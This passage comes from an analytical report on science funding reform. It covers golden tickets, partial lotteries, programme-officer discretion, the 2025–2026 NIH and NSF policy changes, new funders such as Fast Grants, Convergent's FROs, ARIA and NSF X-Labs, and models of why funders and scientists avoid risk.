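If there were one extra place, ranking by average score would select the paper that everyone scored 5. Ranking by highest score would select the paper with an 8. So would ranking by the gap between the top two scores, which identifies papers with a lone supporter. Ranking by variance would not separate the paper with a lone supporter from the one with a lone critic.

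Wang used the gap to represent the signal behind a golden ticket, after adjusting it for the average score and the number of reviewers. The outcome was a paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions, counted over two years. The table shows the results when the number of extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted each year, or 686 places in all:

| Rule | Average citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
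|---|---|---|
| Average score | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Variance | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Lone supporter | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing the papers with the next-highest averages therefore beat choosing those with a lone supporter by 7.75 percentile points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The difference was larger in the other periods and follow-up windows that Wang examined, reaching 12.15 points in one. Choosing by average also had its largest advantage over a lottery, 10.69 points, when places were scarcest, with extra places equal to only 1% of accepted papers.

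Selecting papers with a lone supporter was about as good as drawing lots. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference between them lay within five percentile points of zero. The lone-supporter rule met this standard against a lottery at 10% of places (−3.30 to 0.63) but narrowly failed at 5%, where the interval extended to −5.47. Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which makes the finding of equivalence a little less secure.

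The highest-score rule's advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for papers' average scores, which are usually high when the top score is high. The rule's success therefore doesn't show that enthusiastic reviewers choose better. Wang also took rejected papers that at least one reviewer had scored above the estimated acceptance line and paired each with a paper that had the same average but no such supporter. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the supported papers ranked only 0.17 percentile points higher, well within the margin of error.

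These results are a good reason not to treat an unusually high score as a sign of hidden quality, but they are weaker evidence against golden tickets. Reviewers of a paper can see its results, whereas reviewers of a grant proposal must judge work that has not been done yet. The calculation also does not distinguish reviewers who love one paper from those who give everything high marks. A golden ticket holder has to choose a single proposal and may know something about it that a score does not convey.

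Average citation percentiles are also poor at detecting the rare successes that golden tickets are supposed to find. If a rule replaced one middling paper in every 100 with the most cited paper of the year, the average would rise by only half a percentile point, even though science might gain a great deal. Wang also could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers.

Wang recommends that funders compare real golden tickets with giving the same number of grants to the proposals with the next-highest average scores. Villum's records since 2017 could provide a starting point. But comparing its ticketed projects with rejected ones would not be enough, because only the ticketed ones received Villum's money.

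### What can a partial lottery fix?

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners at random from among them. The panel no longer has to pretend it can tell the 12th-best proposal from the 13th, and reviewers' prejudices can't affect the final choice.

Lotteries differ in which proposals enter the draw. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a ballot for its Explorer Grants after a peer-review filter. The British Academy has used one for its small grants, after assessors judged yes or no on each proposal's quality, according to RoRI's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. In Switzerland, Heyard and colleagues proposed a narrower lottery, only for proposals whose scores are too close to the funding line to separate.

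The width of the draw matters a great deal. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and can support 120. Ranking by score makes the funded proposals better, on average, than the whole pool. If merit and reviewers' errors both follow normal distributions, a lottery would preserve this much of that advantage:

| How the funder chooses 120 proposals | Share of the advantage kept |
|---|---|
| The top 120 by score | 100% |
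| The top 80, plus 40 drawn from the next 80 | 98% |
| 120 drawn from the top 250 | 76% |
| 120 drawn from all 1,000 | 0% |

More reliable scores would increase the advantage but leave the percentages unchanged. A funder can therefore draw lots near the funding line with almost no loss of quality, but a wide lottery needs another benefit, such as cheaper review or fairer treatment of unusual applicants, to justify the larger loss.

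The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has evidence on some of these benefits. According to DORA (2025), a campaign to reform research assessment, the foundation's Experiment! programme for bold ideas made 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications. A jury chose some of the eligible proposals and a lottery chose others. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, an article about science philanthropy, reports that the evaluation found more women and early-career researchers among the grant holders. The jury's and the lottery's choices did not differ in standard measures such as publications and patent applications.

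This suggests that, by those measures, the jury added little once a proposal had passed the first check. But a breakthrough adds no more to a publication count than any other paper, and with 183 grants divided between the two methods, the evaluation could easily have missed a difference in rare successes.

Lotteries can also save work if they are held early enough. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* describes a German scheme that draws lots before reviewers read the proposals, and links the change to lower estimated costs and greater representation of women. However, an early draw means that reviewers cannot help choose who continues.

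Applicants seem willing to accept some randomness. For *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu and colleagues (2020) invited all 325 applicants for Explorer Grants from 2013 to 2019 to complete an anonymous survey. According to Wang, those who replied favoured the lottery by roughly two to one. They had all chosen to enter a competition with a lottery, so other scientists may like it less. Wang also cites a survey by Philipps (2022) in which scientists generally rejected pure lotteries but accepted a draw after peer review.

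AI may strengthen the case for lotteries. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, argue that AI-assisted writing makes weak proposals look polished. In the competition they describe, about 5% of proposals now fall below a 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. If nearly every proposal passes, the ranking is largely a matter of chance anyway. But a lottery would reward anyone who used AI to submit more applications, so the funder would probably need to limit the number of applications per scientist.

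The main weakness of a partial lottery for bold research is that it is neutral. It gives an unusual proposal the same chance as a conventional one, but only if reviewers judge both good enough to enter the draw.

### Do programme officers pick bolder projects?

Unlike reviewers who score one proposal at a time, a programme officer who chooses a whole set of grants can accept that seven of ten projects will probably fail if the other three might be important. She can also avoid funding a fifth project on the same idea. Her discretion is supposed to correct for panels' caution and for their inability to see the rest of the agency's portfolio.

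At the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds energy technology for the US government, outside experts review proposals but a programme director decides. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), whose study Wang summarises, found that directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about and those they described as creative. They found no significant harm to the projects' short-term performance.

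This is the best evidence that someone with discretion will use disagreement rather than avoid it. It fits the experiment by Carson and colleagues, in which scientists slightly preferred divisive projects. In Wang's conference data, selecting papers by variance alone did not clearly beat a lottery, but a director can read the reviews and judge whether the critics have a point.

The study does not show that the directors found more breakthroughs. Short-term performance is a poor measure of work that may take a decade to matter, and finding no significant drop in performance does not prove there was none. ARPA-E also funds technology with a practical goal, so its directors may find progress easier to judge than funders of basic biology would.

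### What did NIH and NSF change in 2025 and 2026?

Both agencies have given their staff more room to choose. NIH's institutes stopped relying on paylines from the January 2026 round of council meetings. They must now consider a proposal's whole review, along with NIH's priorities, the investigator's career stage and existing funding, and the geographical spread of grants. NIH argued that this would make its decisions clearer, because applicants had sometimes found paylines confusing.

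NIH's August 2026 proposal to report three categories instead of final scores would go further. "Most competitive" would cover the top 25% of scores, "competitive" the next 25%, and "not discussed" the rest. Even institute leaders and advisory councils would not see the scores. NIH's main reasons were that scores are imprecise, that written reviews contain information a number leaves out, and that staff could make better use of their expertise if they were less attached to the ranking. NIH also said that NSF and the departments of energy and agriculture already work without such scores.

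The first reason is sound, but categories are a crude remedy. An institute that could fund 12% of its applications would have to choose about half of the "most competitive" ones without knowing their order. If staff chose at random, they would lose about a quarter of the ranking's benefit, as in the lottery among the top 250. Staff would still have the critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores for individual criteria, so they would not choose at random. But the new system would improve on the old one only if their judgement more than made up for the lost information.

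To cope with a record number of applications, NIH has also stopped giving staff a written account of each panel's discussion. They now get a sentence on how far the panel agreed and a list of the main points behind the score. The sentence may help an officer notice a divisive proposal, but it won't explain the disagreement very well.

In December 2025, NSF also reduced the minimum number of reviews for most proposals from three to two, and one of the two can now come from its own staff. It wanted to reduce its officers' workload and the demands on outside scientists. Panel meetings became optional too, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. If NSF's reviewers agree about as much as those in the R01 experiment by Forscher and colleagues, dropping the third review would cut the reliability of the average score from 0.20 to 0.14.

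Cobb reports that NSF's biology directorate still uses panel discussions for proposals with variable scores. This gives divisive proposals further consideration but may not help them, because panel discussions have tended to move more proposals below the funding line than above it.

The White House wants bigger changes. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, published *Science: A New Golden Age* on 21 July 2026. The report argues that higher spending has not brought more breakthroughs and blames an increasingly rigid system. McKenzie's *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (2026) notes that the report recommends golden tickets and says NSF's technology directorate is already piloting them. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* adds that agencies should rely less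 on slow consensus review, support new kinds of organisation such as NSF's X-Labs, and set up units to study how well their funding works. Agencies had 90 days to produce action plans.

NSF responded quickly, opening competitions worth more than $1.5 billion on 17 August. Some will include experiments with award length, proposal design and review methods. NSF also said it was piloting ways to find unconventional proposals that consensus panels might not advance. In September it announced an Office of Metascience (the study of science itself), which is supposed to expand the reforms that work and end those that don't.

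The office could settle some of the questions Wang's study leaves open by randomly assigning selection rules to competitions or panels and following the results. It would still have to decide what counts as a good result. Faherty (2026) argues in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that nobody can yet judge most proposed reforms of the agency, partly because there is no widely accepted way to measure research quality.

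### Does more discretion invite political control?

The case for flexibility depends on staff with scientific expertise using it to find better research. Critics fear that political appointees will instead use it to reward allies and block subjects they dislike.

They have specific reasons to worry. In June 2026 the White House budget office proposed giving political appointees final approval of scientific grants, according to Eos, a science news magazine. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos that the July report included no protections for scientific independence. At a hearing the day after the report appeared, Democrats in Congress questioned whether Kratsios's office was overriding NSF's decisions. Kratsios denied that his office reviewed individual grants, and NSF did not answer McKenzie's question about whether political appointees were involved.

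There are also signs of interference at NIH. UA.News' *US scientist removes cash payments from HIV study*, which relays a report in The Guardian, describes a researcher who dropped monthly payments to participants from her trial after NIH staff objected. It also gives figures from Grant Witness, an independent group that tracks changes to grants. In 2023, 0.4% of renewed NIH grants had changes to their titles, abstracts or public health statements, compared with 8.6% in 2025 and 8.5% in 2026. A new title does not always mean different research, and NIH said experts had evaluated all the revised grants, but a twentyfold increase is hard to explain as routine editing.

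Visible scores make interference easier to detect. If an institute rejects an application at the 3rd percentile and funds one at the 24th, its advisory council can ask why. Under NIH's proposal, both would be labelled "most competitive". The Society for Neuroscience (SfN, 2026) argues that peer review would become more of an eligibility screen, and that applicants, councils and Congress would find it harder to tell when officials had departed from the reviewers' judgement. It accepts that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications, but says they can distinguish one near the top of a group from one near the bottom.

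Keeping the scores would help outsiders notice interference, but would not by itself prevent it, because officials can still cancel or alter a grant after awarding it. A funder that wants flexibility could also require its staff to publish a reason whenever they pass over a better-scored proposal. Officers could then still take scientific risks, but political favours would be harder to defend.

Times Higher Education's *Scholars 'not yet convinced by metascience movement'* reports that some scientists fear the White House could use NSF's Office of Metascience to influence grants. One scholar it quotes wants the evaluators of funding reforms to be independent. That seems wise, since an office that reports to the people who introduced a reform may find it hard to say that it has failed.

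Golden tickets and lotteries are less exposed to this danger than staff discretion, because a scientist on the panel decides how to use a ticket and a properly run draw picks at random. Officials could still influence both by choosing the reviewers or setting the threshold, but they could not easily steer money to a particular applicant.

NIH's comment period on withholding scores closed on 13 October 2026. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) opposed the plan. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, predicted that programme staff would make their own undocumented rankings from the written critiques. He wanted NIH to publish the scores of all applications instead, including rejected ones. That would help researchers study what panels turn down, though some applicants might not want their failures or unfunded ideas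 made public.

In a response posted on 3 November, the Open Research Funders Group (ORFG, 2026) asked NIH to report how uncertain its scores are, experiment with partial lotteries, and pilot any new policy before applying it across the agency. NIH has promised to publish an analysis of the comments, but by early November it had apparently not announced a decision.

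## What have the science funders founded since 2020 done differently?

Several funders founded since 2020 have tried to fix problems that ordinary grants do not address, such as slow decisions and committees that avoid risk. They have shown that a funder can decide in days, set up a temporary research organisation or let one person run a whole programme. It is not yet clear whether these approaches produce more breakthroughs, because most of the funders are young, most of their results are self-reported, and few have a comparison group.

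The table shows the terms of four of these funders. The terms for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, come from its plans for one programme, on the genetics of mitochondria (ARIA, 2025).

| Funder | What it pays for | Size | Length | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants (2020) | A COVID-19 project | $10,000–500,000 | Had to be useful within six months | Reviewers, at first within 48 hours |
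| Convergent Research (2021) | A temporary research organisation | $20–50 million in total | 3–7 years | Convergent and its donors |
| ARIA (2023) | A programme of 10–15 projects | £55 million in total | 6–60 months per project | A programme director |
| NSF X-Labs (2026) | An independent research team | Up to $50 million a year | 2–3 years, with possible renewal | NSF |

### Faster decisions

The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants in ten days in spring 2020. According to *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), applicants needed less than half an hour to fill in the form, and winners got their money within a week. Later rounds took up to two weeks, whereas scientists typically wait hundreds of days to hear from NIH (Fortune, 2023). By January 2022 Fast Grants had paid out all its money, more than $50 million,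 to over 260 projects.

The best-known success of Fast Grants is SalivaDirect, a COVID-19 spit test. Its developers at Yale University could not get timely funding from the university's School of Public Health. In the founders' survey, 64% of recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said it had sped the work up by a few months, according to Marginal Revolution.

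The 64% represents about 52 people. Their answers are some evidence because they knew their own finances, but they could not know whether another laboratory would have done similar work. They may also have felt grateful to the people asking. Fast Grants turned down thousands of applicants, and following up those who narrowly missed funding would have been a better test.

Funders that decide quickly don't necessarily support riskier work. Fast Grants applicants had to show that their work could help with the pandemic within six months, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. That rule would have excluded Karikó's early research on mRNA. Winners could then spend the money as they liked, and some pursued long shots, such as a vaccine against all coronaviruses. A short form also makes it easier to submit an unusual idea. But it gives reviewers less to judge, so they may rely more on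 an applicant's reputation, and critics of fast funding worry about its effects on fairness and transparency.

Public agencies can match some of this speed. In one competition, Germany's Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation (SPRIND) reached its final decision two weeks and two days after the deadline, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Continuing Influence of Fast Grants* (2024). It spent the last two days hearing applicants' pitches, so the process still included a second stage of review.

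### Projects too large for one laboratory

Some useful research tools take a team of engineers several years to build. University laboratories rarely have such teams, and companies have little reason to build something that everyone can use. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a US charity, to build these tools through focused research organisations (FROs). An FRO is a non-profit start-up with 10 to 30 full-time staff that builds one tool or dataset and then closes, joins another institution or becomes a more permanent organisation.

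Convergent had launched ten FROs in the United States by April 2026. One, E11 Bio, aims to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. Another, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, has described methods for analysing the proteins in nearly 30 times as many samples at once. Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, also point to Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs that has become important for AI research in mathematics. Convergent chose Lean early but deserves only part of the credit for its success, because the software already existed.

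FROs' results are easier to check than those of most grants because they can be measured against a specific target, such as cutting the cost of mapping a brain a hundredfold. Judging whether a tool has changed its field is harder. Marblestone and Gamick accept that an FRO has to find users as well as build a working prototype.

Convergent has been open about the problems its focused research organisations (FROs) faced. At first it followed the US defence research agency DARPA in writing numerical goals into contracts. FRO teams found it hard to predict the right goals years ahead, so they now keep a fixed long-term aim and revise their short-term goals several times a year. They also agree on points at which they might abandon the project. Some founders struggled to manage a growing staff or make big decisions quickly, and Convergent now recommends executive coaches and managers with industry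 experience. Raising more money halfway through a project was especially difficult.

This is useful evidence because it goes against the founders' original plan. It also supports Manso's argument that people need room to fail early, since a team held to a three-year-old goal has little reason to try a better method.

### From an idea to a £14 million award

To set up Convergent's first British FROs, ARIA and Convergent invited proposals in ARIA's fields of interest, and nearly 100 teams applied. Convergent chose five for a six-month residency, in which the teams turned their ideas into plans for an organisation. ARIA then agreed to fund two of them, and they launched in April 2026.

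The larger award, £14 million, went to Meridial. Neuroscientists who study the connections between brain cells in fine detail mostly work from still images of removed tissue, so they must guess how the connections change. According to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), Meridial plans to build a microscopy system that can follow the same connections in living animals over long periods. Other researchers could then use it to study learning or test drugs. Echo Labs received £7 million to measure ecosystems and forecast how they will change.

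Only about 2% of applicants won, so the competition was much tougher than an ordinary R01 round. Its main advantage for unusual ideas was that finalists had six months of help before ARIA decided, whereas NIH applicants have to answer most of the reviewers' doubts in the written proposal. But with two awards and no results yet, nobody can tell whether the residency helped Convergent and ARIA choose well. Both awards appear smaller than the $20 million that Convergent treats as a minimum, so the new FROs may need other donors.

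### Letting one person choose

In its own programmes, ARIA relies on a programme director rather than a committee to pick a neglected area, design a programme and decide which projects to expand or stop, with oversight from ARIA's leaders. The law that created ARIA directs it to fund risky and speculative research, and the government has promised it at least £1 billion for 2025–29, according to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. The US health agency ARPA-H also relies on programme managers, who serve for limited terms and back short, applied projects.

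ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes 15 programmes and more than 200 research teams. The agency spent £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, five times as much as the year before, and had £514.1 million in active research agreements.

ARIA has changed course several times:

- **Safeguarded AI**, a programme on making AI systems safe, shifted some of its work towards technical foundations and tools. ARIA's chair says that rapid progress in AI has forced the agency to revise its programmes in that field.
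- **Scaling Compute**, which looks for cheaper AI hardware, did well enough for ARIA to double its investment and announce a £50 million laboratory.
- **Collective Flourishing**, on tools to help groups make difficult decisions, is on hold because its director is on extended leave.

The first two changes show the benefit of discretion, because a director can move money before a grant ends. The third shows the risk of depending on one person.

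ARIA also spent £31.7 million less than its authorised limit. It says that it does not try to use up its budget and that it adjusts funding as evidence comes in. This is sensible for a funder of risky work, since a director who had to spend everything by March would be tempted to keep weak projects going. Some of the underspending may reflect the delays of a young agency.

Most of the achievements ARIA has reported so far are measures of activity, such as how many people attended events or started companies. It also reports that one team making equipment for observing the Arctic built a prototype battery in three months, which could have taken up to four years with traditional funding. But the four years is an estimate, not the time a similar team took with an ordinary grant. Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E is still better evidence on programme directors' choices.

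### Longer support

Other new organisations try to free scientists from short grants by funding whole institutes. The best-known of these in biomedicine is the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California funded by philanthropy. Its scientists developed Evo 2, an AI model that helps predict the effects of genetic changes and design new DNA sequences.

Caleb Watney, who runs a US think tank, argues in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* that a typical NIH grant could not have paid for the computing and staff that Evo 2 needed. He is probably right, but Evo 2, like the vindicated discoveries of Capecchi and Karikó, was picked as an example because it succeeded. To judge Arc's funding model, we would also need to know what its other scientists produced and what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

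New Science, a much smaller US charity, wants to create a network of institutes that do not depend on universities or NIH, which it expects to take decades. So far it has mainly supported young researchers and published reports on how science works. Its 2025 fellows included an undergraduate, who would normally have to wait many years to lead an NIH project. A few fellowships can help talented people start early, but they provide little evidence of whether a new institute would free those people from academic caution.

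Watney's proposal would have brought long-term support into government funding. He wanted US agencies to fund at least 20 independent institutes, called X-Labs, with $10–50 million a year each for seven years. Some would do open-ended basic research, while others would resemble FROs. The agencies would renew no more than 70% of them, to make room for new ones. Under this cap, at least six of 20 institutes would lose their funding even if all 20 had done excellent work, so an institute nearing its review might prefer results that are easy to show.

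NSF announced a quite different version in May 2026, with $1.5 billion over ten years. NSF chooses the topics, starting with scientific instruments and quantum technology. Teams first get up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months of planning, and NSF then decides which to fund for another two or three years. If NSF spends the money evenly, it will have about $150 million a year, enough for three teams at the maximum rate or 15 at $10 million each.

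X-Labs teams will have unusual independence. In its original call, NSF says that they should make decisions "in days not weeks" and that no parent institution should control their hiring, spending or inventions. However, NSF will pay them only after they complete agreed milestones. Convergent found that fixed milestones worked badly. NSF lets teams renegotiate theirs, but a team that needs the next payment still has good reason to promise only what it knows it can deliver. The programme therefore addresses the shortage of money for large teams better than it addresses the caution that short grants encourage.

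Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered*, reports that when NSF invited the first proposals, it had not yet written the criteria for choosing which teams would get the large awards. Officials said they had left some terms open so that teams could propose their own. NSF expected the first planning grants to start in December 2026, and in late November it listed five topics but no awards.

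### What do critics say?

Critics object that funders who move quickly and trust individuals are harder to hold to account. Fast Grants could reply that it spent private money and required winners to post their results publicly. ARIA spends public money and answers to Parliament and the national auditor. It also publishes some unflattering figures, including that only three of its eight new programmes met its target for geographical diversity during development, and that about two-thirds of the value of its awards that year went to London, the East of England and the South East. These checks can catch waste or favouritism, but they can't show whether a director chose the right scientific problem. To find that out, ARIA would need outsiders to compare its projects with similar ones it did not fund.

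Private money also gives donors' tastes a lot of influence. Fast Grants' backers included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Supporters can answer that more funders give scientists more chances, so one panel's prejudices matter less. That works best when the funders think differently, but the new ones have some people in common. Collison, for example, co-founded Fast Grants and advises ARIA. Public funders have tastes too, and X-Labs' first topics match White House priorities.

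The third objection is that the new funders depend on scientists trained on public grants. *Why U.S. science funding needs reform* (Vergano, 2026) reports that NIH alone spent more than $22.6 billion on basic research in 2024. That is over 400 times what Fast Grants raised in total. Marblestone and Gamick reply that FROs should not replace any existing part of science and that most research does not need one. ARIA also gave 38% of its award money that year to universities.

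That is a good reply if governments keep paying for the rest of science, which is less certain in the United States. NSF has cancelled or suspended about 1,400 grants since early 2025, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by 55%, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’*. Congress largely rejected similar cuts for 2026, but a 55% cut to NSF's current $8.75 billion budget would remove about $4.8 billion a year, more than 30 times the average annual budget for X-Labs.

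## Is caution in research funding a bias or a sound policy?

Most of the reforms described so far are based on the assumption that ordinary funders are too cautious. But a panel that marks down risky proposals is making a mistake only if those proposals are worth more, on average, than the safe ones it funds instead. Nobody has measured this directly. The closest evidence, from NIH renewals, suggests that panels may be too cautious, but it has other plausible explanations.

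### Why can a large funder afford more risk?

Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of producing something worth 10 points to science, and a risky one has a 5% chance of producing something worth 200. Their expected values are 9 and 10, so the risky project is slightly better. A scientist who can run only one project may still prefer the safe one, because the risky one has a 95% chance of failing and a failure could end her career.

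A large funder can take a different view because it supports many projects at once. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind (1970) for this argument. If these risky projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that none will succeed is 77% for a funder that supports five and 0.6% for one that supports 100.

Pooling risky projects protects a funder from total failure better than from a disappointing result. On average, 100 risky projects would produce five successes worth 1,000 points in total, while 100 safe ones would produce about 900 points. But the chance that four or fewer of the risky projects succeed, earning at most 800 points, is 44%. A funder that rightly chose the risky projects would therefore appear to have chosen wrongly almost half the time. Even with 1,000 projects of each kind, the safe ones would earn more points nearly a quarter of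 the time.

The protection also depends on variety among the projects. If all 100 risky projects relied on the same theory, and that theory had a 5% chance of being right, the chance that none would succeed would be at least 95%, as it is for a single project.

Another argument for boldness applies to public funders. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) notes that one reason for governments to support science is that companies invest too little in risky research. A public funder that prefers safe projects may be paying for work that companies would have done anyway. Failed projects can also help other scientists by showing them what doesn't work, although the people who ran them get little credit.

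### Does risky research lead to bigger discoveries?

The case for boldness works only if risky projects are worth much more than safe ones when they succeed. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume they usually are, but acknowledge there is little evidence for this. They give the Human Genome Project as an exception, because scientists expected it to be both valuable and very likely to work. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry calls the link between risk and important discoveries a widely held assumption. He is not sure it is true, though he says he has not examined the evidence closely.

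*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), a study of research in biomedicine and chemistry, offers some support for a link between novelty and impact. Novel research strategies were more common in highly cited papers, and in papers by winners of 137 scientific prizes, than in papers generally. However, the comparison covers only published work, so if novel projects more often end without a paper, it makes them look more successful than they are.

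The study also suggests that scientists take more risks than they would if they cared only about citations. Unusual work may therefore produce more of the greatest successes without earning more citations on average. Whether a funder should prefer it then depends on how much more one great discovery is worth than several useful ones, which citation counts cannot measure.

### Why might a sensible funder be cautious?

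Applicants may be too optimistic. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite research on overconfidence among experts, including a study of the benefits that researchers expected from new cancer treatments. In the example above, if the risky project's true chance of success is 3% instead of 5%, its expected value falls from 10 to 6. The same two-point error would lower the safe project's value only from 9 to 8.8. The risky project is better only if its chance of success is above 4.5%, and probably no one can estimate the prospects of frontier research that precisely.

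Pooling many projects does not help with this problem. If a funder supports 100 projects that each have a 3% chance of success, it can expect about 600 points instead of the 900 it would get from safe ones. The error would also be hard to detect, because even if the true chance were 5%, the funder would have about a 26% chance of seeing three or fewer successes.

Public funders also have to justify their spending to politicians, who may prefer steady results to many failures and an occasional triumph. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers add that pressure for quick results and the use of publication and citation counts make funders more cautious. These pressures explain caution better than they justify it, because they do not make safe projects better science. They would still be a sound reason for caution if a run of failures could lead a government to cut the research budget.

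A charity with a small budget is in a similar position. If it can afford only five risky projects, all five will probably fail, and its donors may leave. But science as a whole does not need every charity to succeed. If 20 such charities each supported five risky projects, the chance that all 100 failed would again be 0.6%.

### How can funders tell bad luck from idleness?

When a project produces nothing, the scientist may have taken a sensible risk that did not pay off, or may simply have done very little work. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use a mathematical model to show how this problem can discourage risky research. Their model concerns the rewards that the scientific community gives its members, including jobs, funding and prestige:

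1. Each scientist chooses how much risk to take (*r*) and how hard to work (*e*), both on a scale from 0 to 1. Hard work has a personal cost, but a risky project is no more tiring than a safe one.
2. The project produces either nothing publishable or a result of some value to science. More risk makes failure more likely but makes a publishable result more valuable on average. More work improves the odds.
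3. The community sees the result but not the risk or the work behind it, so it can base rewards only on results. The total available for rewards depends on how much useful science the community produces.
4. Scientists prefer a secure livelihood to a gamble with the same average reward.

In the main numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*) and its average value is *r*. A scientist's expected output is therefore

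*s* = *er*(1 − *r*)

The table shows what happens when scientists work as hard as they can (*e* = 1):

| Risk (*r*) | Chance of a publishable result | Average value if publishable | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.33 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Science gains most when *r* is 0.5, even though half of the projects then fail.

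If the community could see how hard people worked, it could give every hard worker the same reward whatever their results. A failed project would not reduce a scientist's reward, so she would have no reason to avoid risk. This would work even if nobody could see how risky her project had been.

When a researcher's effort is hidden, rewarding publication and failure equally would give her no reason to work. The community therefore has to reward publication more, which discourages risk. If every publication earned the same reward, she would choose the safest project (*r* = 0), which is certain to be published if she works hard, but her papers would be worthless.

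Rewarding papers in proportion to their value works better. With Gross and Bergstrom's figures for the burden of work and the dislike of uncertain rewards, the scientist would choose *r* = 1/3 and produce an output of about 0.22. To get her to choose 0.5, the community would have to reward major discoveries even more and leave less for modest ones. Half of the scientists would then publish nothing, through no fault of their own.

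Gross and Bergstrom compare two ways of setting scientists' rewards. A hypothetical planner who cared mainly about scientific progress would accept the insecurity that comes with uneven rewards and get an output of 0.25. Scientists who set their own rewards would share them more evenly and produce only 0.203, or 19% less, but they would be better off because the security is worth more to them than the lost rewards.

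In this model, caution is a reasonable choice for scientists, but the public gets less science for its support. The planner is not a realistic alternative. Judging the value of discoveries takes specialist knowledge, so a planner would have to rely on the scientists' own opinions.

The model may also explain why a funder would invite risky proposals and still ask what an applicant's last grant produced. The funder cannot observe directly how hard the applicant worked, but past papers are evidence of it. The lower renewal rates for risky R01s could arise the same way, even if reviewers did not object to risk itself.

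Gross and Bergstrom's proof that scientists would take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects just the chance of publication. Scientists were also too cautious in a second numerical example, where effort improved the quality of publishable results as well, but the researchers could not prove that this always happens.

They also assumed that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project. Real scientists can combine safe and risky projects, and can often get something useful from a failed one. A long record also makes it easier to distinguish an unlucky scientist from an idle one, and in Manso's model the timing of successes can help too. The conflict is probably weaker for established scientists than for newcomers with one grant.

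Some journals already make failure less damaging for researchers by accepting a study's design before anyone knows the results, an arrangement called a Registered Report. Gross and Bergstrom think this could encourage some kinds of risk-taking, but note that other scientists must first approve the design, which may count against unconventional ideas. The arrangement also suits surveys and clinical trials better than mathematical or theoretical work.

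Caution can also spread without anyone deciding that it is worthwhile. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) reports simulations of scientific communities in which successful research strategies spread. Risk-taking was more likely to prevail when successful risky projects earned larger rewards. If those rewards are too small, cautious laboratories can become dominant even when bolder ones would do more for science. The fact that most scientists are cautious is therefore poor evidence that caution is good policy.

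### What would show that panels are too cautious?

The best test would compare the risky and safe grants that only just won funding. If panels demand more from risky proposals, the weakest risky projects they fund should turn out better, on average, than the weakest safe ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this approach from the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination. For example, if a bank demands stronger finances from one group of borrowers, the least qualified people it accepts from that group should repay more reliably than the least qualified it accepts from other groups.

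A test for excessive caution should compare the weakest safe and risky projects that a panel funds, rather than the averages. Suppose a fair panel funds every project with an expected value of at least 5. The safe projects it funds are worth 5, 6 and 7, and the risky ones are worth 5, 10 and 15. The risky projects average 10 and the safe ones average 6, even though the panel held both to the same standard. If the panel had required risky projects to be worth at least 8, it would have rejected the one worth 5. The weakest risky project it funded would then have been worth 10 and the weakest safe one 5, and that gap would be a sign of excessive caution.

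A fair comparison would also need a very large number of grants. With the 5% chance of 200 points used earlier, the average result of 1,000 risky projects would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the true difference of 1 point between the risky and safe projects. Researchers could detect a much larger difference with fewer grants, but they would learn almost nothing about rare successes from a few dozen.

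### Is the penalty larger where it makes least sense?

Azoulay and Greenblatt did not have the scores they needed to compare grants near the funding line, so their first alternative was to ask where the risk penalty is largest. They argue that funders should tolerate more risk in novel areas, where nobody knows much about which projects will succeed and one success could open up a whole field. A larger penalty in those areas would be hard to reconcile with good policy.

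Two of their four measures clearly support this. When they compared the most novel 5% of grants with the rest, the penalty for pivoting to a new subject was about two-thirds larger, and the penalty for standing out from other grants was more than twice as large. The other two measures, extreme outcomes and disruption, showed no clear difference.

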